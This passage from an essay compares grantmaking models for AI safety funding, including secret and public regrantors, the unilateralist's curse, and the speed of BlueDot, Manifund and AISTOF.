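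But the example leaves out that funding all 100 projects costs ten times as much as funding ten. The conclusion also depends heavily on how bad the worst projects are. In a second version, two projects are worth 1,000 points each and three do 1,000 points of harm each. Funding everything then loses 1,000 points, and the person replying agreed that careful filtering would matter a lot in that case. Another commenter pointed out that a startup investor can lose only the money invested, while a grantmaker can make the world worse.

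### The dispute over secret regrantors

When the Future Fund announced its program in February 2022, a reader asked whether it would name its regrantors. The fund said it had no plans to do so "for now." That July, a commenter on the post by Beckstead and colleagues also asked for a list of regrantors.

Jeff Kaufman replied that the program was meant to use what regrantors already knew, not to appoint 100 more grantmakers for people to apply to. Ryan Carey raised a more serious objection, writing that a public list would make the system easy to game and leave it vulnerable to single regrantors funding harmful projects.

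This is a version of the unilateralist's curse in which the applicant can approach one regrantor after another. If each regrantor has a 5% chance of backing a bad project, someone who knows only two has about a 10% chance of getting it funded, while someone with a list of names passes 50% at the fourteenth approach. The list also helps good applicants. If each regrantor has a 30% chance of backing a good project, an outsider who meets two has a 51% chance of success, and one who can approach 14 is almost certain to succeed. Keeping the list secret therefore protects the program from persistent applicants with bad ideas, but does so by making funding harder to get for everyone who doesn't already know a regrantor.

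Another commenter, Gavin, worried more about flattery and would probably have declined to be a named regrantor. Linch, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, shared the fear but wasn't sure flattery was a worse problem for grantmakers than for anyone else with jobs or prestige to offer. Gavin thought it was, because listening to applicants is a grantmaker's job, whereas most people can ignore a request for an introduction.

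Gavin also saw drawbacks to secrecy, including favoritism and pressure to socialize in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the field's funders live. The open call had offset these by giving outsiders another way to seek funding, but it had closed by July, and the fund had no plans for another in the next few months. Linch suggested that people without contacts apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had more capacity to evaluate them than many regrantors did. This was good advice in 2022, but the Long-Term Future Fund has since closed.

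Gavin proposed a compromise: regrantors would post anonymous descriptions of what they wanted to fund, with an application form attached. This would have addressed flattery and some of the unequal access, but not favoritism, since outsiders still couldn't have checked whether a regrantor was funding friends. To allow that check, the fund could have named the regrantors and their grants once the six-month budgets expired. Applicants wouldn't have known whom to lobby while there was money to spend, although regrantors who expected another budget might still have wanted to stay anonymous.

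Manifund made the opposite choice a year later and named all its regrantors from the start. Almost immediately, outsiders used this information to question a budget given to the founder's wife.

Openness has not made access equal, because regrantors whose names are listed still don't have to read a proposal. It does make it easier to notice when an applicant pitches the same project to several regrantors. On a public page, a regrantor can see whether others have asked hard questions or lost interest. The Future Fund's regrantors had no such page, so only its staff could have noticed that a project had been submitted twice.

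### Speed without regrantors

BlueDot shows that a small staff can be as fast as any regrantor. According to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, an application takes about 15 minutes, and the program has awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 grants for AI safety and biosecurity. BlueDot made nearly all of these in 2026, at well over 100 a month, compared with about ten a month by Manifund's regrantors in their 2025 program.

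Part of the explanation is that BlueDot used narrow criteria. BlueDot's *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, written when the limit was $10,000, describes how staff looked for work already in progress, a specific cost holding it up and a reason to think the work mattered. For grants above $5,000, they might add a short call. The current program is broader and will also pay for time to explore something new.

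BlueDot also knows many of its applicants. People who have taken or taught its courses, or who are active in the field, are more likely to get a grant. Through the courses, staff learn some of what a regrantor learns from colleagues and friends, and they learn it about far more people. But BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India, so it could not have paid someone living in China to travel to a conference, as Kidd did for $502.

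BlueDot takes longer to make larger grants. Its *Grants* page lists 84 Career Transition Grants worth $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each, which take 12 days on average. Seed Grants for new projects average about $79,000 and take around four weeks. That is still faster than most funders, but a Manifund regrantor who already knows the founder could probably be faster.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is designed to give larger sums quickly. JueYan Zhang runs it with the equivalent of about one full-time staff member. According to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, the fund has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants. These include $4.6 million to 46 projects through Manifund, an average of $100,000 each. The fund publishes no decision times, so its speed is hard to check. Manifund estimates that the fund gave $15 million in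 2025, more than ten times what Manifund's own regrantors gave in an average year.

This fund has the least public accountability of the fast programs. It has no open application or working website, and Manifund's database itemizes only 9% of its estimated giving. Its donors may know much more, and they can stop giving if they are unhappy. But its grants depend on the judgment of one person, JueYan Zhang. Schmidt Sciences' short profile *JueYan Zhang* also lists Zhang as a Speculator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so someone who applies to both funds may be evaluated by the same person twice.

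A donor who only wants speed can do without regrantors. BlueDot is faster for very small grants and gives every applicant an answer, and one trusted full-time grantmaker can give out more money than a dozen volunteers. EA Funds hopes that full-time staff will make the Transformative AI Fund fast too, and has promised quarterly reports with figures on how the fund is doing.

Regrantors are most useful when they find people who would never have applied for funding. A Future Fund regrantor contacted Braden Leach, who had written a paper but had not submitted an application. Three of Joel Becker's first eight grantees asked for money only because of him. EA Funds argues for open applications because they can turn up projects that no funder would have thought to ask for. Each approach probably finds people the other would miss.

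Regrantors also bring different tastes. BlueDot's staff can make 1,000 quick decisions, but any blind spot they share affects all of those decisions. A dozen regrantors who disagree can each fund something the others would refuse. The same independence causes the unilateralist's curse, so an operator can't remove all of that risk without losing the benefit.

Regrantors started only 16 of the 54 projects they funded through Manifund in 2023. A good open call could have considered most of the other 38, and perhaps decided on them sooner.
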